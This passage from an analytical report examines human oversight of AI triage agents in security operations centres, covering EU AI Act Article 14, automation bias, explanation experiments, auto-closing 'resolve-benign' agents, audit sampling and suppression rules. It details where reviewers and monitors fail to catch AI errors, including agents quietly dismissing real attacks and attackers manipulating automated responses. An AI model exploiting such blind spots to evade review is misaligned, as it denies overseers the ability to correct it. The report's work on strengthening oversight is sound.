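The result also depends on whether the analyst sees the machine's verdict first. In the phishing trial, participants who saw that the machine had cleared a message were more likely to agree, whether or not the clearance was correct. Agreement is more informative when analysts decide without seeing the agent's output, although they and the agent may still make the same mistake.

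Finally, an agreement rate can wrongly suggest that someone reviewed every alert. Stellar Cyber's product closed 64% of the alerts in its trials as false positives, and the company says it does this before a human opens them.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, but as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawmakers adopted in July 2026, postponed it. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, it will apply from August 2, 2028.

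Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers (the organizations that use the systems) must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The law presumes that a system that meets these standards complies with the matching requirements, so providers still lack an official benchmark for adequate oversight.

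Most SOC detectors will probably fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page names cybersecurity monitoring for energy networks as an example of AI that is not high-risk. The page relies on draft guidelines, but it is supported by the Act's preamble, which excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components (*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ai-act-law.eu). A tool that used the same logs to manage or evaluate employees might still count as high-risk under another heading.

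SOCs are therefore a useful test of whether the law's demands are realistic. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that a high-risk system must allow its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What overseers must be able to do | What happened in SOCs and related experiments |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Six US Navy analysts had no clear idea how their machine-learning tools arrived at a score |
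| Remain aware of automation bias | Analysts in the phishing trial knew the agent's true error rates and still let through 46% of its false clearances |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only 39% of the explanations that Moosmann and colleagues collected for correct decisions identified the cause of the alarm |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | University analysts changed 36 of 108 verdicts, and staff at Target and 3CX dismissed correct warnings |
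| Intervene in the system or stop it | Analysts at some outside firms can notify a customer but cannot cut a connection |

An organization can provide the last two abilities fairly easily by giving reviewers a button and the authority to press it. But an override helps only if the reviewer can tell which verdicts are wrong. That depends on understanding the system and interpreting its output, where the record is weakest.

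Awareness of automation bias may help less than the law's drafters hoped. Training can teach people that they tend to over-rely on machines without helping them notice when they are doing it.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organization could satisfy much of this with manuals, job descriptions and a working stop button, without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and regulators or courts could read that word as requiring evidence of results.

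In one case, the article does demand an act of checking. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. (Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.)

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the phishing trial, 54% of informed analysts confirmed a false accusation. If two reviewers with that error rate made their mistakes independently, both would confirm 29% of false accusations. If both made mistakes on the same cases, the figure would stay at 54%.

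### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and concludes that they assume people can oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. The rules then provide a false sense of security. A government can justify adopting an algorithm too flawed to use alone by pointing to the person who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the vendor and the agency.

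*It is Not Yet Another Tool* notes that the SOC analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. A ticket that proves only that the analyst was present is enough to assign that responsibility, so an organization can hold analysts accountable for errors they had little chance of catching.

The evidence still suggests that reviewers are of some use. The analysts at the SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied dismissed false alarms about five times as often as real ones, and the informed analysts in the phishing trial reversed wrong verdicts far more often than correct ones. Reviewers like these are unreliable as a last line of defense, but they can still reduce the number of missed attacks.

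The best reply to Green is that the objection defeats rules that treat a reviewer's presence as protection, but better rules are possible. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also spread the work across several layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear. Developers look for patterns across many cases, which may reveal faults that no reviewer could recognize in a single case, and can retrain the system. Compliance staff can enforce legal obligations.

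Article 14 partly fits this reply. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute a reviewer for a sound system. Kasneci and Kasneci would go further and have organizations test whether reviewers have the time, evidence, expertise and authority to change an outcome.

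Green could accept most of this. Green's proposal would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit both to public review. The remaining dispute is whether an organization may start using a system while it gathers that evidence.

There is a case for starting early in a SOC, because many alerts already go uninvestigated, so waiting has its own risks, and the organization that takes the risk usually bears much of the loss. When a benefits office relies on untested reviewers, their mistakes harm applicants, who had no say in the arrangement and may have no way of discovering that the system was wrong. Green's demand for evidence first is much stronger for the benefits office.

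## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

People can correct a machine's mistakes only if they recognize them, and the usual proposal for helping them do so is to attach an explanation to each verdict. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed expected explanations to help. But there are very different kinds of explanation, and some expose mistakes much better than others.

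### What an explanation explains

Suppose a laptop in a company's payroll office sends two gigabytes of data to an outside server at 2 a.m., and a machine-learning detector labels the transfer malicious. The verdict is wrong, because the data was sent by a new backup program that the IT department had installed the previous afternoon. The analyst might see any of the following along with the verdict.

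| | What the analyst sees | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation of the model** | "Main reasons for the score: time of day, amount of data, rare destination" | Not directly. All three really did raise the score |
| **Explanation of the event** | "An intruder copied payroll files and sent them to an outside server" | No. The story is false but fits the facts in the alert |
| **Evidence to check at its source** | A link to the log of which program sent the data | Yes. The log names the backup program |

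An explanation can be accurate about the model even when the model's verdict is wrong. *PROVEX* (2025) describes an intrusion detection system that explains its alerts. The system flagged a harmless maintenance process because the process was behaving unusually, and the explanation correctly gave this as the reason. The paper acknowledges that such an explanation might justify a false positive. The explanation could also help an analyst who knows about the maintenance see where the model went wrong.

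Analysts most want to know what happened on the machine, and an explanation of the event addresses that question. Language models write such explanations fluently, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a model's stated reasons support its answer without necessarily reflecting how the model reached it. Those reasons may also be false.

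Checkable evidence lets the analyst test the AI's verdict without trusting its explanation, though the AI may still select which evidence appears. A link to the network log would have confirmed that two gigabytes left the laptop, but would not have shown which program sent them.

### Tests with security staff

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the average difference in accuracy between these two groups the explanation's behavioral value. It re-analyzes two earlier experiments. In the one on detecting deception, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

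Researchers studying oversight also need to report results separately for cases where the machine's verdict was wrong. If a machine is right 95% of the time, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer errors. Three studies have examined explanations with security staff, and none reports how often people caught a wrong verdict.

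*Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) reports interviews with ten people from one SOC in Norway. Participants saw two alerts about a network scan, in which someone probes a machine for openings. One alert came from a written rule that fires when an address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation and with two common kinds of explanation, SHAP and LIME. SHAP replaces parts of the input with random values and calculates how much each part contributed to the score. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simpler model to the results.

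Both methods produced a short list of influential features, such as a packet lifetime value of 254. One participant liked seeing features "I never would have thought of checking". But participants saw no time advantage over the written rule. They thought the neural network's alerts required more skill and came with too little explanation to support a decision. Many also wanted more information about the model as a whole, which the researchers had expected to matter only to its developers. The study collected opinions about two examples and did not measure accuracy or speed.

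Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did measure decisions. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, and each participant saw four alerts with each of four styles of explanation. The first style was a confidence bar, and the second was a written reason of two or three sentences. The third, the counterfactual, stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar with a written reason that participants could open.

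| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid style was significantly better than the confidence bar or the written reason alone, but not significantly better than the counterfactual. Each percentage is based on 96 judgments, so the 17-point gap between the best and worst styles is a difference of about 16 judgments.

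These results show that presentation matters, but not that it helps people catch errors. Every participant saw some explanation, so there is no baseline without one. The paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how accurate people were when it was wrong. Trust rose in the same order as accuracy across the explanation styles, as we would expect if the better styles had simply persuaded people to follow an AI that was usually right. Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, notes that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically but doesn't say how often.

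The largest of the three studies, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), relies on analysts' stated preferences, drawn from a survey of 248 SOC staff and interviews with 24. Analysts preferred a short summary, signs of an attack that they could recognize, and clear next steps. During triage, most had little use for charts showing which features had influenced the model. They were also willing to accept a less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That preference could be dangerous, because an explanation can seem relevant even when the AI's verdict is wrong.

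The paper also reports a simulated comparison on ten alerts. With explanations adapted to the analyst's role, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported workload fell by 18%. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper does not give the number of participants. The trust result also doesn't show whether they caught the model's mistakes, since a model can be wrong with high confidence.

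Even an accurate confidence score can mislead an analyst who forgets that the threshold for escalating an alert depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%, but a score of 30% might look like a reason to close the case. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a corrected probability and a recommendation based on this threshold. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the harm from errors. But their simulated "over-trusting analyst" was just a rule that escalated alerts scoring at least 70%, and they have not yet run their planned study with people.

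### When checking is worth the effort

Experiments outside security show more about when explanations work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

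In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, seeing the route made people accept fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them took so much effort. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

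Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The earlier rule for investigating alerts, *p* × *q* × *L* > *C*, also applies to checking a verdict. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the verdict is wrong (*p*), times the chance that the check would reveal the error (*q*), times the loss avoided (*L*), exceeds the cost of the check (*C*).

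Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong and missing an error is as bad for the reviewer as losing 100 minutes. Investigating a case from scratch reveals 90% of errors, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 minutes. But it takes ten minutes, so the reviewer accepts the verdict unchecked. If an explanation takes two minutes to check and reveals 80% of errors, checking it saves four minutes on average and is worthwhile. If an explanation takes one minute to read but reveals only 10% of errors, reading it saves half a minute on average, so the reviewer is better off skipping it.

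The same comparison explains the result for small mazes. If solving the problem takes no longer than checking the explanation, people who care about the answer can solve it themselves, and the explanation adds little. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task, as long as the check can expose the error.

The mazes always met that last condition, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. Wrong explanations in a SOC may have no visible flaw, like the justifications that Bono planted in the phishing trial. Reading such an explanation takes little effort but may not help a reviewer find the error.

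Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to how long a reviewer should keep checking. In Lijo's model, finding an error takes an average of *t* minutes if there is one to find. As the reviewer checks without finding anything, the chance that an error remains falls, and so does the value of another minute. If a missed error costs *L* minutes later and repairing it now costs *R*, the best point to stop is when the share of cases with an undetected error has fallen to

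*t* / (*L* − *R*).

With Lijo's example values of *t* = 5, *L* = 600 and *R* = 10, that share is 0.85%. The machine's error rate does not appear in the formula. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, a reviewer should check each one for about nine minutes, which gives a catch rate of 83%. If a better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, about four minutes is enough, and the catch rate falls to 58%. The same number of errors gets through in both cases, so the better machine has saved time without making the final decisions more accurate. (Once the machine's error rate falls below 0.85%, checking no longer pays, and further improvements do reduce the errors that get through.)

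Making errors easier to find has a different effect. If evidence beside the verdict cuts *t* to 2.5 minutes, a reviewer of the first machine should check for about six minutes, and half as many errors get through. This assumes that reviewers know the machine's error rate and bear the full consequences of a miss, which is often untrue of SOC analysts. Lijo has tested two of the model's predictions, though on an AI reviewer rather than people. When told that the drafts it was checking contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

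### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. When people immediately saw the wrong suggestion and its explanation, 8% of their answers named the right ingredient. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, with no significant difference between the three versions. People who worked without any AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so forcing recovered less than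 half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the pictures, people's accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset nearly all of the gain when it was wrong.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait is longer than the 19 seconds per alert that the Illinois SOC's analysts would have had in the earlier calculation. Deciding first takes at least as long as working without the machine. In the phishing trial, analysts took about 58 minutes to review 25 emails without the agent's verdicts and 50 with them. Analysts who decided first would have lost that eight-minute saving and then needed more time to settle disagreements with the agent. A SOC could limit the added time by using this method only on a sample of cases or on those where a mistake would be most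 serious.

Newer tests give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in a study with 373 participants, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that people who enjoy it gained more from forcing.

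*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method, in which people see only part of an explanation and have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept wrong answers with partial explanations than with none, but *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked better still. This fits the argument that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, since a complete path is easier to verify than half of one.

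*ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, lists evidence for and against each type of event without recommending one. Its designers wanted to avoid over-reliance, but they also worried that delaying the AI's recommendation could make experienced analysts trust it too little. Leaving out the recommendation prevents analysts from approving it without checking, but weighing all the evidence takes longer than confirming a conclusion.

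It is also uncertain whether analysts would put up with forcing. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals may tolerate this when the stakes are high, but that people usually abandon demanding systems in routine work. SOC triage is both high-stakes and routine, so analysts could react either way.

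### Persuasive explanations and checkable sources

The most serious objection to explanations is that they can make wrong answers more convincing. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults, who each answered eight two-choice questions with help from what they believed was a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

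| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Correct answers rejected (wrongful override rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, so their rejections did more harm than good, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong when they guess. With sources, people rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones.

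The time participants spent suggests that some were checking the answers. People with sources but no explanation spent 30 seconds longer than people with neither when the answer was wrong, but only 11 seconds longer when it was right. Kim and colleagues suggest that people slowed down when a source contradicted the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for this reason.

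Explanations can also contain clues to their own errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were less likely to accept those answers. The draft in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that wrongly reported malware also contradicted itself by stating that the search had found nothing. But a more capable model may contradict itself less often and still be wrong.

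The other main objection is that long explanations overload analysts. An analyst interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Several others skipped detailed scores and charts. The researchers drew a curve from the interviews in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. The curve is a rough summary of opinions, and the amount of detail that produces the most trust may not be the amount that helps people catch the most errors.

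Checkable sources avoid part of both problems, because a reviewer can test one decisive fact without accepting the model's explanation or reading all of it. But in the experiment, only about a quarter of participants opened a source when they had the chance. Participants accepted 68% of the wrong answers when given sources alone, and 77% when given sources with an explanation. Some also found answers more credible just because they had links. All the links led to real and relevant pages, whereas language models sometimes invent sources or cite pages that do not support the answer.

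In the phishing trial, analysts had to open a folder to find the evidence, and having it available there was not enough. At the university SOC, screenshots appeared beside the agent's findings, so analysts could check each lookup at a glance. The evidence most likely to help is therefore specific and shown close to the claim it supports. For the payroll laptop, the analyst would need to see the log entry that names the backup program next to the IT department's record of installing it. An intruder could give malware the backup program's name, but would find it harder to forge the installation record.

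## Taking people out of part of the review

Even when the right log entry appears beside a verdict, someone has to read it, and a SOC with thousands of alerts a day has too few people to read every entry. SOCs therefore let software block attacks, suppress alerts that are usually false and, increasingly, close whole cases, so analysts see only what remains.

### Filters and suppression rules

At the Illinois SOC, an automatic blocker handled 45% of alerts. Other software sorts alerts before an analyst sees them. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver and Batta, 2024) describes a statistical filter for products that can raise tens of millions of alerts a day for a single customer, and reports that it improved the ratio of real threats to noise sixfold. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, by Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), presents a system that closes harmless alerts automatically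 by imitating analysts' past decisions, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025). Such a system can also learn analysts' mistakes. If analysts routinely dismissed correct warnings from a detector they distrusted, the system may dismiss them too.

Analysts can also add an exception to a rule that raises too many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,000 detection rules. One rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Defender's own upgrades kept setting it off, so in 2022 a maintainer made the rule ignore accounts that belong to machines instead of people. The fix was sensible, but the rule contains no instruction about when to reconsider it.

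Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. Adding one takes a minute, and people do it when the noise annoys them. Removing one requires finding out why it exists and whether the reason still applies, and nobody is assigned to do that. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that depended on a file's path by choosing the right filename. The study did not count attacks that used these exclusions, and SOCs may maintain their own exclusions better or worse than this public project does.

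Some alert suppression is now on by default. Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026) reports that built-in rules for handling low-severity alerts took effect after an opt-out period that began on January 25, 2026.

### Agents that close cases

According to Microsoft's documentation, the phishing agent that Bono tested starts work whenever a relevant alert appears. It labels and resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert malicious. A Microsoft blog post says that in most organizations more than 90% of the emails employees report are harmless, so analysts may see fewer than one in ten.

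The phishing version is generally available. Microsoft is also previewing versions for cloud and identity alerts, including alerts about attempts to disable security tools and about accounts that attackers have taken over by guessing common passwords. Bono's trial tested only emails, so its results are weak evidence of how safely an agent can close the other alerts.

The number of SOCs that use such agents is hard to establish. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) puts stand-alone AI agents for SOCs at 1% to 5% market penetration and calls them "embryonic", according to Dropzone AI, a vendor that sells one. The Gartner report puts AI assistants inside existing products at 20% to 50%. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people for another vendor, Prophet Security, in which 40% ran AI in their SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting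 it. That 40% covers any use of AI, including tools that only write summaries. Among teams that had built their own AI tools, 46% had scrapped or replaced them.

First-hand accounts are also mixed. Microsoft (2026) says its phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu write in *REFINE* (2026) that language-model agents applied directly to triage still fall short of operational requirements, because priorities and business context differ between organizations and keep changing. In late 2026, then, agents that close cases are on sale and in use, but probably only a small minority of SOCs rely on them for most of their alerts.

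### The case for "resolve-benign"

Under what Microsoft calls "resolve-benign", analysts see only the emails that the agent has flagged. Bono argues that this saves a lot of time, accounting for roughly four fifths of the productivity gain in the trial. Bono also argues that it reduces protection only slightly, because analysts who see that the agent has cleared an email tend to agree, even when the agent is wrong.

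The evidence on protection is less reassuring than the evidence on time. With an agent that recognizes 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, analysts working under resolve-benign would find 70% of them, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that protection does not suffer. But the paper gives three points as an example of an acceptable margin, and a trial of this size could not rule out a larger loss.

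Microsoft (2026) overstates the benefit in its announcement, which claims that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The trial's 6.5 figure was for malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time. The share of malicious emails found rose only from 79% to 88%, even with an agent that made no mistakes.

### A queue of 1,000 emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 200 are malicious. The agent flags 80% of the malicious ones, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious.

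| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent flags** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Agent clears** | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Under resolve-benign, nobody reviews the 800 cleared emails, so all 40 attacks among them get through. If analysts did review them and missed 46% of the attacks, as in the trial, they would catch about 22. They would also wrongly flag 14% of the harmless emails, or about 106.

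At the 1.8 minutes that informed analysts spent on each harmless email, reviewing all 800 would take 24 hours. (Read literally, the 50.5 seconds per email in the paper's mislabelled table would make it 11 hours.)

Analysts also wrongly override 12% of correct accusations, which lets through another 19 attacks under either policy. Resolve-benign therefore misses 59 of the 200 attacks, and full review misses about 38. Bono is right that analysts often agree with the agent's mistakes, but full review would still catch more than a third of the attacks that resolve-benign misses.

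Whether this is worth the effort depends on what a missed attack costs. If an analyst's hour costs $60 and each false alarm takes another ten minutes to settle, the review costs about $2,500, or $116 for each attack caught. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. At that cost, the review saves money on average if more than one in about 42,000 missed phishing emails leads to a breach. The actual rate may be much higher or lower. An employee has already found each of these emails suspicious, so the danger comes mainly from colleagues who received the same message and did not report it.

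A SOC with a fixed number of analysts also has to consider what else they could do with those 24 hours. Reviewing the 200 flagged emails would uncover about 141 attacks in roughly nine hours, or one every four minutes. Reviewing the cleared emails would uncover one every 67 minutes, even before counting the false alarms. If only 10% of reported emails were malicious and the agent were equally accurate, finding each attack among the cleared emails would take two and a half hours. Analysts should start with the flagged emails. After that, they might find more by working through neglected alerts from other detectors. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) tests triage software on 74,909 alerts from a working SOC and treats the problem this way, as a choice of which alerts to escalate when capacity is limited and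 some errors are more serious than others.

Resolve-benign also removes the only people who routinely had a chance to notice the agent's false clearances, a drawback the calculation leaves out. Suppose the agent deteriorates and recognizes only 50% of malicious emails, while 80% of the emails it flags are still malicious. It would then clear 100 malicious emails instead of 40 and flag 125 emails instead of 200. Analysts would see a shorter queue with the usual share of real phishing, just as they would if attackers had sent fewer emails.

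Microsoft's performance page for the agent would not reveal the change, because it shows daily activity, average triage time and use of computing capacity, but no error rate. Analysts can correct a verdict and use the correction to teach the agent about similar emails, but only if they open the case. Crowley sees the danger of AI in SOCs as less that it will perform badly than that "no one will know when it does."

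### How agents dismiss real attacks

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied how agents come to close cases wrongly. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and had five agent designs investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best design, which made at most three searches before deciding, dismissed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%.

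The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking agents to review their own conclusions made their decisions worse overall. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The agents also didn't consistently investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though closing it might mean nobody would look at it again.

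The SOC might not notice any of this. Most alerts were harmless, so by the paper's figures, about 92% of the alerts that the best design dismissed were harmless too.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires more evidence to dismiss an alert. One agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third closes the alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five designs. Extra checking also takes more computing. Wei and colleagues' system of cooperating agents took about two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for a single agent with the same tools.

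The low miss rate may not carry over to a working SOC. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, without any AI. Triage is harder when the same rule fires for both attacks and harmless activity. Still, requiring stronger evidence to close a case than to escalate it makes sense wherever nobody reviews closed cases.

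### How many closed cases to audit

A SOC that stops reviewing every closed case can still check a random sample. *APHRODITE*, an early paper on reducing false alarms, describes a classifier by Pietraszek that regularly sent randomly chosen alerts to an analyst instead of processing them itself.

If a share *m* of closed cases is malicious, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, the SOC needs

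*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*),

which is roughly 3 divided by *m*. Auditors make mistakes too, so the last column assumes that they recognize 83% of the malicious cases, as the control group in the phishing trial did with the emails that the agent wrongly cleared.

| Share of closed cases that are malicious | Audits needed, perfect auditors | Audits needed, auditors who recognize 83% |
|---|---|---|
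| 5% | 59 | 71 |
| 1% | 299 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,608 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,092 |

In the example of 1,000 emails, 5% of the cleared emails are malicious, so 71 audits are enough, and they would take about three hours instead of 24. The auditors should not see the agent's verdicts. At the control group's false-alarm rate, they would report about 27 of the 71 emails, and only three of those reports would be right, so an expert has to make the final decision on each report.

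This many audits can reveal a problem but can't measure it precisely. A SOC needs around 460 audits to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. Auditing also stops few attacks directly. The 71 emails would include only three or four of the 40 malicious ones, but each one found lets the SOC search for similar messages and correct the agent.

Random audits become impractical when errors are very rare. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) advertises a product that sorts alerts for analysts. If its figure means that 0.07% of the alerts it calls benign are malicious, auditors who made no mistakes would still have to review 4,279 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one malicious alert. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 700 hours. A SOC that closed 4,000 alerts a day at this error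 rate would dismiss about 1,000 malicious ones a year. The 99.93% figure also doesn't prove that the product can recognize attacks, since calling every alert in the Illinois log benign would have scored about 99.99%.

### Test attacks, hunting and limits on agents

Planted test cases let a SOC measure an agent's detection rate even when real attacks are rare, because the SOC decides how many attacks to include. If it sends 100 simulated attacks through an agent and the agent recognizes 80, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 71% to 87%. The SOC can also test its human reviewers by planting wrong verdicts, as Bono did.

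Planted test cases have to be realistic. If a fake alert had no matching activity in the logs, the agent's searches would find nothing, and it might dismiss the alert for a reason that would not apply to a real attack. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of attack that their designers thought of, so a SOC still needs random audits to find mistakes that nobody expected.

Neither method will find attacks that no detector flagged. For those, analysts have to hunt through the logs without waiting for an alert. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 22% of respondents set priorities for hunts through a formal process, while about 16% did not prioritize them at all. Crowley adds that the results of informal hunts rarely lead to better detection rules. If a hunt finds an intrusion, analysts can also expose an agent's mistakes by checking whether it had closed an earlier alert about that intrusion.

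A SOC can also limit the damage from mistakes that these checks miss. Quarantining an email is easy to undo, but deleting it may not be. An agent could therefore have permission to quarantine emails and close routine alerts, while a person approves deletions and actions that would shut down important systems. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute paper, Enriquez (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate automated responses into disrupting the organization they are supposed to protect.

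Anyone can reopen an alert that an agent wrongly closed, but that won't undo the theft of data in the meantime. Rules that require approval for drastic actions don't prevent this mistake, because closing an alert looks reversible. A SOC could forbid agents to close alerts about administrator accounts or disabled security tools, keep the logs for every closed case, and give each suppression rule an expiry date so that somebody has to justify renewing it.

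### Skills that analysts no longer practice

All these safeguards depend on people who can recognize an attack. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes can add to the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the abnormal situations, which require the most skill. But people who rarely do the job by hand get out of practice. Bainbridge also noted that the operators of the time had learned their skills through manual work, and that later generations could not be expected to have them.

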